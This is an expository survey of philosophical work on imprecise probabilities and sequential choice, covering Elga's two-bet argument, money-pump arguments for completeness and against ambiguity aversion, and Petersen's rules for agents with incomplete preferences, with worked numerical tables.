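If she refuses A, she will be free to refuse B, and refusing both is inadmissible. If she accepts A, the sequence is admissible whether she accepts or refuses B. She must therefore accept A, and may then do either. Unlike maximin, the rule can be applied without predicting her choice about B, because both choices are admissible once she has accepted A.

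Sud proves that this works for any finite series of choices between two bets on the same proposition, provided the agent knows the whole series in advance, cares only about money and doesn't change her opinion. Each choice has a pivot, the probability at which the two bets are equally good. Take the last choice whose pivot lies inside her range, and call that pivot λ:

- At that choice, both bets are best at p = λ, because λ is where they tie.
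- At later choices, all her functions agree, so whatever they recommend is best at λ too.
- At earlier choices, taking the bet that is best at λ guarantees that the rest of the sequence will also be best at λ. If she took a bet that is not best at λ, she could later complete an inadmissible sequence, so the rule forbids it.

Everything she does is therefore best at p = λ, which gives her a plan representation for the whole series.

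In Elga's case, the pivot for B is 0.4, so the agent chooses as if p were 0.4. If B came first, she would choose as if p were 0.6, the pivot for A. The order of the offers therefore determines which probability represents her. Sud acknowledges that some people find this odd, though he does not. The rest of her credal set may hardly matter. Even if her range were from 0.39 to 0.99, she would have to accept A, a bet against rain, when it came first. Her behaviour fits a probability function, but we can learn little from that function about how likely she thinks rain is.

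The rule also breaks down in a slightly more complicated game. Michael, who has no idea how likely some proposition q is, chooses one of doors 1, 2 and 3, and then one of doors 4, 5 and 6. His credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1. His total winnings, in dollars, if q is true and if it is false are:

| First choice | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
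| Door 2 | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

Whether or not q is true, doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6, and doors 2 and 4 pay less than doors 1 and 6. No probability makes door 3 followed by door 4 or 5 the best sequence. But at the second choice the agent may open any of doors 4, 5 and 6, because door 4 is best when q is likely, door 5 when it is unlikely and door 6 in between. So whichever door he opens first, he may then complete a sequence that no probability function fits.

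Under maximin, Michael would choose doors 3 and 6, which guarantee at least $9 and are best for any probability of q from 1/2 to 2/3. A more permissive rule has no such solution if it must also ignore the past. Sud concludes that Elga's original argument fails but can be repaired with a harder puzzle.

He mentions another such puzzle, which he credits to Seamus Bradley. It can be illustrated with two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and another that pays 1 if it doesn't. The agent must add a small bonus to one ticket and then choose which ticket to keep. If she can't compare them, she may keep the ticket without the bonus, whichever one she added it to. She would then have done better, whatever the weather, by adding the bonus to the ticket she kept.

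### Can she predict what she will do?

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that the maximin reply misdescribes people with imprecise credences. Someone might be offered, for 45 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. She may hesitate, then answer on a whim, and she could easily have answered differently with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets. A precise credence of 0.5 makes her answer unstable in this way only at a price of exactly 50 cents, whereas credences ranging from 0.1 to 0.8 make it unstable at every price from 10 to 80 cents.

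Such a person often can't predict her own choices. Taking bet B after refusing A is like paying 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, well within the range where her answer could go either way. But the maximin agent accepts A only because she knows how she will respond to B. A defender might say that her credal set shifts from moment to moment, or that maximin is only a rough model of her behaviour. Either would explain why her answers vary, but then she could no longer rely on her prediction about B.

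Mahtani strengthens Elga's argument by noting that people with imprecise credences typically have unstable betting behaviour. An acceptable rule must respect this instability and still make it irrational to refuse both bets. Maximin and the midpoint rule fail because they make an agent's betting behaviour too stable, and permissive rules fail because they let the agent refuse both bets.

The narrowing rule also fails if her answers can vary over time. Suppose a bookmaker offers her two $1 rain tickets at ten o'clock, one for 50 cents and the other for 51. She accepts both, but the betting slips blow away and he offers them again five minutes later. Mahtani thinks she could reasonably refuse both this time. The rule forbids this, because accepting the 51-cent ticket would already have removed every probability below 0.51 from her set.

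Mahtani thinks the planning and sequence rules could be kept if they applied only when the agent needs to make a plan or when her choices form a single sequence. The agent would then be free to vary her answers about the tickets, but not to refuse both of Elga's bets. This would restore a plan representation in the very cases where it seems to matter, but defenders of these rules still have to explain why Sally should treat bet B differently after refusing bet A.

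Sud's rule seems to do fairly well against this challenge in the two-bet case, since accepting A protects the agent even if her answer about B is unpredictable. Michael's game is harder for the rule, because no first choice there protects her from her own whims. A maximin theorist can also resist Mahtani's starting point. Mahtani herself allows that someone might adopt an arbitrary policy for cases their evidence doesn't settle, and so have imprecise credences but stable behaviour. If a rational agent can know in the same way that she follows maximin, she can predict what she will do about B, though this describes an ideal agent better than it describes most people.

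Precise credences don't easily explain why refusing both bets is irrational, either. If someone can have them and still bet unstably, they don't explain it. If they require stable betting, then everyone who hesitates over the 45-cent ticket is irrational. Elga could say that such people only fall short of an ideal, but Mahtani thinks that refusing both bets is foolish in the everyday sense, so a standard that only ideal agents meet can't explain why it is wrong. However, an ordinary person can avoid the mistake by adding up the payoffs, whatever her credences.

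### Changing one's mind

Moss denies that refusing both bets is always a mistake. In her 2015 paper on credal dilemmas, an agent with imprecise credences identifies with one precise credence function in her set when she makes a decision, and acts on it. The agent may later identify with a different function, even if she has learned nothing new.

Moss's main example, which Lennertz quotes, concerns an elderly mother who will move in with either you or your sister in a distant city. A psychologist will recommend whichever home would make her happier, and you can't tell which one that is. After much thought, you conclude she would be happier with you. A friend then offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother would use the buses. The next morning you have second thoughts and expect her to live with your sister. Another friend offers you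 six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you refuse because you'll need the miles to visit. Accepting both offers would have left you with an extra bus ticket. Moss thinks it was rational to refuse both, even if you knew from the start that both offers were coming, because you changed your mind.

Refusing both of Elga's bets has the same structure, but Moss thinks it is usually irrational. People can rarely switch quickly and effortlessly from one precise view to another and back. Someone who refuses B straight after refusing A has probably not changed her mind, in which case she has failed to act on the function she identifies with. Mahtani finds this persuasive and replies with a case in which the offers come close together and the proposition is one that nobody would agonise over. Moss would agree that refusing both bets in such a case is irrational.

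On this view, the agent has a plan representation while she identifies with one function and conditions it on what she learns. After she changes her mind, a different function represents her, and Moss sees no general requirement that one function fit both periods. Whether the agent must have a plan representation therefore depends on her psychology, whereas Elga thought the structure of the offers required one. This is a plausible account of the bus tickets, where a night passes between two considered judgments. It is less clear why someone who could foresee the change shouldn't have accepted the first offer as a precaution.

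Lennertz suggests that "identifying" with a function means accepting a proposition about probabilities, such as that the chance of rain is 60%. Accepting a proposition in this sense means relying on it when making a decision, whether or not one believes it. He also notes that if people could identify with any function at any moment, Moss's rule would permit exactly what the permissive rule does. Her answer to Elga therefore depends on there being limits on which functions people can identify with at a given moment.

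Lennertz cites Bradley's objection that some of the replies to Elga conflict with how people choose between bets on Ellsberg's urn. On Moss's view, someone with Ellsberg's preferences would have to change her mind between the two pairs of bets, because no single probability function fits those preferences. But people who make these choices usually stand by both at once.

### Whether rationality applies across time

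Brian Hedden rejects the demand for consistency over time. On his view, known as time-slice rationality, what an agent ought to do now depends on her present beliefs and desires, and her earlier choices matter only through what she now believes about them. He calls cases like Elga's diachronic tragedies. In these cases, each choice can be rational even though together they leave the agent worse off than another sequence would have. She never has the whole sequence as an option, because she can decide about only one bet at a time.

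Sud describes a variation in which an agent called Annie decides about bet A, and her twin Anjali, who has the same beliefs and cares only about how much money Annie gets, then decides about bet B on her behalf. The possible winnings are the same as before. If both twins refuse, it seems less obvious that either has been irrational. Sud takes this as evidence that it matters whether the same person makes both choices. A time-slice theorist can instead argue that if two people can each choose rationally and miss the $5, so can one person at two different times. On this view, the feeling that she must have made a mistake comes from treating her as a single chooser.

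Hedden's view removes the demand for a plan representation, but it doesn't always excuse an agent who refuses A. Her present beliefs include beliefs about what she will do next. If she expects to accept B after accepting A and to refuse it after refusing A, then accepting A has the higher expected value on every function in her set, and refusing it is a mistake at that moment. If she has no idea what she will do about B, refusing A may have the higher expected value on some functions in her set, and refusing B may have it on others when B is offered. She can then refuse both bets, and so miss $5, without making a mistake at either time.

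## Money pumps, 2022 to 2026

An agent who refuses both of Elga's bets misses a sure $5, but she ends up no poorer than she started. In a money pump, she pays for something she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) treats only the payment as a sign of irrationality, because in some infinite decision trees nobody can avoid missing a sure gain. For example, suppose someone keeps offering you more money, but takes it all back and charges a fee if you never stop accepting. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later.

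The agent must know the whole decision tree in advance, because otherwise she might lose money only through ignorance. As Rabinowicz puts it, the clever bookie who exploits her doesn't know more than she does. Gustafsson defends the axioms of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments. His argument for completeness, the axiom that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences, is the most direct threat to imprecise credences.

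### Pumps that preferences only permit

In the earlier rain example, ticket A pays 1 if it rains and ticket B pays 1 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent has Bewley's incomplete preferences and her credal set contains every probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7. A third ticket, A−, pays 0.05 less than A whether or not it rains. She prefers A to A−, but she can't compare B with either of them.

She holds A. Someone offers her B in exchange and, if she accepts, then offers her A− for B. Neither trade on its own goes against her preferences, but making both leaves her 0.05 worse off than keeping A. Each trade has a one-choice representation, since the first is best for any p up to 0.5 and the second for any p from 0.525, but no single p makes both trades best.

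Her preferences permit this pump but don't force her through it. She could keep A, or trade once and keep B. Gustafsson points out that an exploiter couldn't rely on such a scheme, because he might only end up swapping one ticket for another. He still thinks that an agent who makes both trades must have gone wrong somewhere, and he locates the mistake in the first trade:

- Making both trades is irrational, because she could have kept A.
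- If a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- The second trade isn't irrational. She has no preference between B and A−, and the fact that she used to hold A is a sunk cost.
- So if she makes both trades, the first one is irrational.
- Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later. So the first trade is irrational even if she goes on to keep B.

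Under the resulting rule of precaution, the agent must not give up an option if doing so leads to a choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to that worse version.

Someone who accepts Levi's or Hedden's view of separate choices will resist the second step. Gustafsson reports a counterexample from Rabinowicz, in which an agent is undecided between two rankings. One ranks B above A above A−, and the other ranks A above A− above B. Trading A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and trading B for A− is an improvement on the second, but making both trades is worse than keeping A on either ranking. Gustafsson replies that the example treats each trade as if it were the only one. Rabinowicz suggested adding that the agent wrongly expects to keep B, but Gustafsson thinks a requirement on sequences would still have no effect if it never ruled out anything at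 any particular moment. Elga makes a similar complaint about rules that forbid refusing both bets without forbidding either refusal.

### A pump that forces her to pay

Following the precaution rule protects the agent from the two trades, since she will refuse the first. Gustafsson's next tree turns the rule against her. She again starts with A, and at each step she can stop with what is offered or go on:

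| Step | If she stops | If she goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A less 0.05 | Step 2 |
| 2 | A less 0.10 | Step 3 |
| 3 | B | Step 4 |
| 4 | B less 0.05 | She keeps A |

She works backwards from the end. At step 4, she has no preference between A and B less 0.05, so she might choose either. At step 3, she can take B or go on. Going on might leave her with B less 0.05, which is worse than B, or with A, which is no better for her than B, so the precaution rule tells her to take B. At step 2, stopping gives her A less 0.10 and going on leads to B. She can't compare these, so she might do either. At step 1, stopping gives her A less 0.05. Going on might leave her with A less 0.10, which is worse, or with B, which she doesn't prefer to A less 0.05. So the rule tells her to stop immediately and pay 0.05, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

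No probability function makes this plan best, since keeping A pays 0.05 more whether or not it rains. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, so an agent's preferences can be complete even if she hasn't compared every pair. An agent with a credal set has incomplete preferences in this sense, because she still wouldn't rank the tickets after considering them carefully.

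### Is the precaution necessary?

The main objection is that she can refuse every offer. Suppose she is certain that she would keep A at step 4. Paying 0.05 at step 1 then protects her from a mistake she is sure she won't make. But Gustafsson's argument for precaution makes no assumption about what she expects to do, so it implies that she should pay anyway.

He suspects that the objection rests on the idea that it would be irrational for her to break her rule or plan at step 4. She might, for instance, follow a plan unless she comes to prefer something else. He grants that if rationality required her to stick to the rule or plan, the pump would fail. But he sees nothing irrational in dropping the plan at step 4. When she planned to keep A, she rejected the plan ending in B less 0.05 only because she could have had B for nothing. By step 4, B is no longer available, so that reason no longer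 applies.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that plans bind us by themselves. However, the agent can accept that taking B less 0.05 would be permissible at step 4 and still be sure, from her own habits, that she won't take it. Gustafsson allows that what she expects to choose later may affect what she should do now. If someone trades A for B with good reason to expect that she will keep B, but then takes A−, she seems to have predicted wrongly, but not to have chosen irrationally at either step. That casts doubt on his first premise, that making both trades is always irrational.

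Bradley and Steele's permissive rule, in Molinari's sequential form, doesn't require precaution either. At each step, she could end up keeping A if she goes on, and under at least one function in her set, stopping is no better than keeping A. So she may go on at every step and keep her ticket. The rule also lets her pay at step 1, so it permits the pump but doesn't force it.

Writers on AI have taken up the same dispute because they want to know whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. It argues that one assumption crucial to the argument for completeness is probably false. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability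 as the premise behind his third step. According to this premise, whether a choice is rational depends only on the part of the tree that the agent can still reach. An agent who may also consider the options she has passed up can refuse anything worse than one of them. Petersen has since developed a rule for incomplete preferences along these lines.

### Ambiguity aversion with complete preferences

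A maximin agent can compare any two tickets, so the argument about preference gaps doesn't apply to her. Ellsberg denied that people with the preferences he described were "throwing away utility" by choosing dominated strategies. An earlier LessWrong post, *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, likewise claims that ambiguity-averse agents cannot be money-pumped. Elga and Gustafsson argue that they can, and their proof assumes very little about how the agent represents her uncertainty.

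They consider an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive, both now and after she learns something. She has clearer evidence about some proposition H than about another proposition U. All the bets have the same two possible outcomes, one of which she prefers to the other. Her preferences are:

1. She prefers a bet on H to a bet on U.
2. She prefers a bet against H to a bet against U.

H might be that a fair coin lands heads, and U that there is extraterrestrial life. But H needn't have a known chance, and the agent might regard every proposition as somewhat ambiguous. If H is more ambiguous than U, an agent with the same preferences seeks ambiguity, and the proof applies to her as well.

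Elga and Gustafsson's main assumption, Learning Elimination, concerns what an agent prefers after learning some proposition E that she doesn't treat as negligible. Suppose acts X and X′ have the same outcomes as each other wherever E is true, and so do acts Y and Y′. Then, after learning E, she finds X at least as good as Y if and only if she finds X′ at least as good as Y′. They illustrate this principle, which applies consequentialism to what the agent learns, with the numbered lottery.

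Let S be the proposition that H and U match, which Eva and Stern also used in their proof. The results of the four bets are:

| Bet | Match: both true | Match: both false | Mismatch: only H true | Mismatch: only U true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On H | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| On U | Wins | Loses | Loses | Wins |
| Against H | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins |
| Against U | Loses | Wins | Wins | Loses |

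If there is a match, the bet on H does as well as the bet on U, and the bet against H does as well as the bet against U. If there is a mismatch, the bet on H does as well as the bet against U, and the bet against H does as well as the bet on U.

The agent can't treat either a match or a mismatch as negligible. If she ignored the possibility of a mismatch, she would be indifferent between betting against H and betting against U, contrary to her second preference. If she ignored the possibility of a match, a bet on H would be as good as a bet against U, and a bet on U as good as a bet against H. Her first preference would then make her prefer betting against U to betting against H, which also contradicts her second preference.

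How she would compare the bets against H and U after learning of a mismatch divides into two cases, since her preferences are complete.

She would prefer the bet against H. After a mismatch, the bet against H is equivalent to the bet on U, and the bet against U is equivalent to the bet on H. By Learning Elimination, she would also prefer the bet on U to the bet on H. After a match, she would be indifferent between the two. So although she now prefers the bet on H, she will find the bet on U at least as good whichever answer she hears.

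After a match, she would be indifferent between the bet against H and the bet against U. So whichever answer she hears, she will find the bet against U at least as good as the bet against H, although she now prefers the bet against H.

In both cases, hearing the answer is certain to change one of her initial preferences. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal.

### From the reversal to the payment

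Let X and Y be the two bets between which her preference reverses, where X is the one she now prefers. To build the pump, Elga and Gustafsson assume that she prefers any act to the same act with a small penalty, and that if she prefers X to Y, she still does when X carries a small enough penalty. They can then define X− as X with a small penalty, and X−− as X− with a further small penalty, with both penalties small enough that she still prefers X−− to Y.

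She starts with X−. At the first step, she can swap it for X−− and stop, or keep it and learn whether H and U match. If she keeps it, she can then swap it for Y. Whether or not they match, she will find Y at least as good as X, and X better than X−, so she will strictly prefer Y to X−.

The coin from the dilation example provides numbers. The agent follows maximin, H has probability 0.5, and the probability of U, written u, ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Each bet pays 1 if it wins. After a mismatch, she values the bets against H and U equally, so the second case applies. X is the bet against H, and Y is the bet against U. With penalties of 0.1, she values them as follows:

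| Act | Before the answer | After either answer |
|---|---|---|
| X, the bet against H | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| X− | 0.4 | 0 |
| X−− | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Y, the bet against U | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If she waits for the answer, she will exchange X− for Y. She foresees this and values Y at only 0.1 now, so she takes X−−. She has paid 0.1, though she could have kept X− by turning down both offers.

Backward induction usually assumes that an agent would choose rationally at every point in the tree, including points she could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call that assumption implausible. Elga and Gustafsson avoid it by supposing, for contradiction, that the agent rationally declines to pay. She can then reach the later choices without having done anything irrational, so she will choose rationally there and take Y. But in that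 case she should have paid, so declining is irrational.

Two appendices extend the result. One weakens the first preference, so that the agent need only find the bet on H at least as good as the bet on U. In the first case of the proof, Elga and Gustafsson add a small penalty to the bet on U that applies if there is a mismatch. She then strictly prefers the bet on H to the penalised bet, and the preference still reverses if the penalty is small enough. This requires the further assumption that making an act worse throughout a non-negligible proposition makes it worse overall.

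The other appendix covers agents without foresight. Suppose the maximin agent starts with the bet against U and a bonus of 0.1, which together she values at 0.2. She will swap them for X−, which she values at 0.4, because she expects to keep X− or gives no thought to later trades. After either answer, she exchanges X− for Y, which leaves her with her original bet but without the bonus.

Elga and Gustafsson exclude agents for whom ambiguity only breaks ties, because some expected-utility maximiser would behave the same way. They also acknowledge that inferring irrationality from money pumps requires further argument, including a proof that suitable alternative preferences can't be money-pumped. This is easy to prove for expected-utility maximisers in finite decision trees, because they are dynamically consistent and so no other available plan does better than theirs in every state.

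### How the two arguments fit together

Elga and Gustafsson divide theories of ambiguity by whether they allow gaps in preferences. They count Levi's and Bewley's theories among those that do, and Gustafsson's argument for completeness applies to these. Maximin and many other theories rank every option. The first step of the new proof doesn't apply to an agent who follows maximality, because the bet on H is worth 0.5 and the bet on U is worth anything from 0.1 to 0.9, so she prefers neither bet to the other.

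Unlike Epstein and Le Breton's theorem, Elga and Gustafsson's new argument covers agents whose preferences between bets vary with the size of the prize. It requires an agent's two preferences to hold for only one pair of outcomes. It also shows that she will pay, whereas a violation of dynamic consistency shows only that her preferences change.

The argument against incomplete preferences is weaker, because it requires the agent to guard against choices she may be certain she won't make. The maximin agent, by contrast, strictly prefers Y to X− after hearing the answer, and if she chooses by that preference, she is right to expect to end up with Y. Even if both arguments succeed, they don't establish expected utility theory, and neither does Epstein and Le Breton's theorem, because they still allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

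### Premises that the agent could reject

No published reply to Elga and Gustafsson seems to have appeared yet, but the older defences of ambiguity aversion suggest where she might resist.

A resolute agent can accept the proof that her preferences reverse, but she rejects the assumption that she will act on her later preference. Her best plan is to decline the first offer, take the bet against U after a match and keep X− after a mismatch. After a match, the bet against U pays the same as the bet against H without the penalty, so this plan is worth 0.45 to her in advance. After a mismatch, the plan requires her to keep X−, which she then values at 0, when she could have something she values at 0.1.

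Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because it means choosing against one's own preference. The plan was once a way to avoid a worse arrangement, but after the mismatch she prefers the alternative. He adds that if she can bind herself to the plan, doing so should appear in the decision tree as a separate option, and that option could have drawbacks that make it unattractive. These replies seem strong against someone who claims to be serving her current preferences, but McClennen, in defending resolute choice, had already denied that current preferences should determine what an agent chooses.

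Machina's agent would reject Learning Elimination instead, because she thinks what she would have received in the other case still matters. She might point to fairness, where past chances seem to count. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that concerns about dynamic inconsistency apply to preferences for fairness as well as to ambiguity aversion. Gustafsson answers Machina's example of the mother by treating fairness as part of the outcome. But there seems to be no comparable difference between winning the bet against H after a match and winning it after a mismatch.

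An agent with a rectangular credal set avoids the proof's conclusion at an even earlier step. Her enlarged set gives H and U the same range of probabilities, so she is indifferent between betting on H and betting on U, and lacks the two preferences that begin the proof.

Plan-dependent updating is the most complicated case. Elga and Gustafsson compare Learning Elimination to a condition in Hanany and Klibanoff's paper, which their agent can satisfy within any one tree. In the pump above, her best plan is the resolute agent's, so after a mismatch she must update in a way that supports keeping X−. She could do this by retaining only functions with u of at least 0.55. She would then also prefer betting on U to betting on H, as in the first case of the proof, so her preferences still reverse, although nobody is offering her those two bets.

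An exploiter could build another tree around the bets on H and U. In that tree the agent would need to keep the bet on H after a mismatch, which she could do by retaining only functions with u of at most 0.45. She rejects the premise that her preferences after learning of a mismatch are the same in every tree. Gustafsson objects to revising one's preferences to avoid exploitation, because the original preferences still seem irrational if one has to abandon them. That objection doesn't clearly apply to her, since she keeps her original preferences until the news arrives, and everyone's preferences between bets change with news. A more troubling problem is that her opinion after the same news depends on which tree she is in, as with the urn.

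## Choosing whole plans, 2023 to 2026

Elga's two bets and the money pumps work against an agent who judges each offer separately. If she instead applies maximality once, to whole plans at the start of the decision tree, and then carries out the plan she picks, she will not refuse both of Elga's bets, because accepting both is $5 better than refusing both under every probability function. If her credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8, she may plan to accept both bets, only A or only B. Each of these plans is best for some p in her set, so she has a plan representation whichever she picks.

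### When a permitted plan has a representing function

Comparing whole plans doesn't always work this well. In Sud's game, Michael opens one of doors 1, 2 and 3 and then one of doors 4, 5 and 6, with no idea how likely some proposition q is. Four of his nine plans are best for no probability of q:

| Plan | If q is true | If q is false | What beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1, then door 5 | $5 | $9 | Doors 2 and 6, which pay $7 or $12 |
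| Door 2, then door 4 | $9 | $6 | Doors 1 and 6, which pay $11 or $7 |
| Door 3, then door 5 | $4 | $11 | Doors 2 and 6, which pay $7 or $12 |
| Door 3, then door 4 | $12 | $3 | Only a mixture |

The mixture in the last row uses a random device that picks doors 1 and 4 with a 55% chance and doors 1 and 6 with a 45% chance. On average it pays $12.10 if q is true and $3.70 if q is false. If Michael has no such device, maximality permits door 3 followed by door 4, and his behaviour then fits no probability function. If he has one and would be bound by its result, the mixture rules out that plan even if he never uses the device.

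This holds in general because plans are themselves options. If the menu contains every mixture of her plans, and her credal set is closed and convex, Walley's result implies that any plan that maximality permits has the highest expected utility under some probability function p in the set.

The same p then fits her later choices. Let E be a piece of news, x her plan, and y a plan that differs from x only in what she does after E. Write V(x | E) for the expected utility of x given E under p. Switching from x to y changes the expected utility of the whole plan by

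p(E) × [V(y | E) − V(x | E)].

Since x is best under p, this can't be positive. So if p(E) is positive, V(y | E) is no higher than V(x | E), and following x after E is still best once she has conditioned p on E.

If p(E) is zero, the change is zero whatever she plans to do after E. Suppose one function in her set gives rain zero probability, and she can plan to take either $10 or $5 if it rains. The two plans are equally good under that function, so maximality permits her to plan to take $5. She avoids this problem if every function in her set gives positive probability to everything she might learn.

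She also has to carry out the plan. If she plans to accept only bet B, she refuses A, but she may then refuse B too if she applies maximality again to the remaining options. Similarly, Michael may plan to open doors 3 and 6, open door 3, and then switch to door 5, although maximality ruled out the combination of doors 3 and 5 at the start. A mixture of plans does not help him, because the mixtures that beat his new choice all began with another door.

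### Strong Maximality

To prevent this, a rule must specify how an agent's earlier view of a plan should affect her later choice. Petersen's rule does so by building on one that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*.

Bradley thinks that preferences with gaps need not be transitive. In his example, a teacher knows three students' marks only as ranges:

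| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because each is clearly better at one subject. She doesn't rank Ann against Carol, because their ranges overlap in both. Transitivity would require her to put Ann above Carol, but Bradley doesn't think she is irrational if she declines to.

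Now suppose the teacher must give one of them a prize. Maximality permits her to choose Ann or Carol, since she ranks nobody above either of them. Bradley objects that Carol is only as good as Bob, who is ruled out because Ann is better. Under his rule, Strong Maximality, the teacher removes every option that is worse than another available option, then every option she finds equal to one she has removed. She repeats these steps until there is nothing more to remove, which leaves only Ann.

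The procedure could remove every option. Bradley proves that it leaves at least one option in every finite set if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. This condition forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next.

He also proves that if preferences are transitive, Strong Maximality permits the same options as maximality. This condition holds for an agent with a credal set who prefers one option to another only when it has higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. If x has higher expected utility than y on every function, and y and z have the same expected utility on every function, then x has higher expected utility than z on every function. So Strong Maximality makes no difference for her, and anything new in Petersen's rule must come from how it treats time.

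### Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) tries to show that an agent can have preferences with gaps and still never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permitted at some point in a tree if

- Strong Maximality permits it among the plans still available, and
- no other plan that meets this condition was "more choiceworthy" earlier.

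Suppose the agent has traded rain ticket A for ticket B and can now keep B or swap it for A−, the slightly worse version of A. With a credal set from 0.3 to 0.7, she can't compare B with A−. But at the start, the plan ending in B was acceptable and the plan ending in A− was not, because she could have kept A. The rule therefore requires her to keep B.

Petersen's results hold only if "more choiceworthy" means that one plan was acceptable at the earlier point and the other was not. It can't mean "preferred" here, because the agent never preferred B to A−.

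The rule also protects her from Gustafsson's four-step pump. At the start, the only acceptable plans are those that end in A or B without her paying anything. She therefore turns down the two offers that would leave her with a worse version of A, and if she also turns down B, she must keep A at the last step. With Elga's bets, the rule requires an agent who has refused bet A to accept bet B.

In each case, she treats her last choice differently from someone who faces only that choice. Someone who started with B may swap it for A−, and someone who was never offered bet A may refuse bet B. The rule therefore violates consequentialism in the sense used in dynamic choice, so it is open to Elga's objection to the planning rule and to Gustafsson's doubts about keeping to a plan after the reasons for it have lapsed.

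Petersen can reply that the rule only breaks ties, and never requires the agent to choose an option when she prefers an available alternative. This is an advantage over resolute maximin, which can require her to keep to a plan she now strictly prefers to drop. The reply doesn't answer Elga, who denies that rationality can require her to break the tie in one direction because of something she did earlier. But anyone who insists that refusing both bets is irrational needs some way to forbid the second refusal, and a rule that overrides none of her preferences seems a modest one.

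Petersen proves results for naive and sophisticated choice. He gives no proof for resolute choice, where he takes the result to hold by construction:

| Way of choosing | Result | Conditions beyond Suzumura consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, with no chance events | She ends only with outcomes that were acceptable at the start | None |
| Naive, with chance events | A plan is acceptable after an event exactly when it was acceptable before | Stable preferences, and an event's probability doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it |
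| Sophisticated | The same, using backward induction | Stable preferences if there are chance events |
| Resolute | She never carries out a plan that was unacceptable earlier | None, since this is how resolute agents choose |

When a plan involves chance events, he also assumes that she values it at the average value of its continuations, weighted by their probabilities. His naive agent makes a new plan at each step, but she is less naive than the name suggests because she checks each plan against her earlier view of it.

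Sophisticated choice needs the new rule. Working backwards, an agent may find several acceptable options at a later point. The usual method is to consider each in turn, solve the rest of the tree on the assumption that she will choose it, and compare the solutions. Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Ann now or wait and choose between Bob and Carol. If the teacher assumes she would pick Bob, she should choose Ann. If she assumes she would pick Carol, she may choose either Ann or Carol. That leaves Ann and Carol, whom the teacher can't compare, so she may wait and pick Carol. Yet Strong Maximality permits only Ann when the teacher considers all three students together. The final comparison leaves out Bob, who provided the reason for rejecting Carol. Using Dynamic Strong Maximality in the backward induction restores that reason.

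Petersen has since returned to the problem in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which his page lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the paper characterises the most permissive preference-based choice rule of its kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. An agent with a credal set has such preferences if she prefers one option to another only when all the credence functions in the set agree on that ranking.

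Neither condition in the 2023 rule guarantees a plan representation. Without mixtures, Michael may still open door 3 and then door 4, since no single plan beats that one. The rule makes the agent stick to plans that were acceptable at the start. Whether a probability function fits those plans depends on the convexity conditions above.

### The coin example as a test

Petersen assumes throughout that the agent's beliefs are precise, so the gaps in her preferences come from her values, as with someone who can't compare concert tickets with museum passes. He uses a representation theorem from Bradley that also allows imprecise beliefs, but leaves out such beliefs to keep the analysis simple.

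In the coin example, H is the proposition that a fair coin lands heads. Before deciding whether to bet on H, the agent can either hear whether H matches U or pay 0.05 not to hear. The probability of U, written u, ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

If she applies maximality to whole plans, she won't pay, because hearing the answer and betting whatever it is does better under every function. Nor will she plan to decline whatever the answer. That leaves three plans:

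- Bet after either answer, which is best when u is from 0.4 to 0.6.
- Bet only after a match, which is best when u is at least 0.6.
- Bet only after a mismatch, which is best when u is at most 0.4.

Once she has picked one of these plans, she will never prefer to drop it, because a later choice that was better under every function would have improved the whole plan from the start. This argument works only if each function gives the answer a positive probability, but the functions don't have to agree on that probability. So this part of Petersen's result still holds when beliefs are imprecise.

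If she is free to switch between acceptable plans, she may decline after either answer, since each refusal belongs to some acceptable plan. But no acceptable plan contains both refusals, and no u fits what she would do in both cases. An observer who watches her hear only one answer will see nothing wrong, because some u fits what she does in that case.

To rule this out, she has to count what she would have done after the other answer as part of her plan. Checking that her present choice belongs to some plan that was acceptable isn't enough. She has to remember which plan she adopted, or coordinate her choices on the two branches in some other way.

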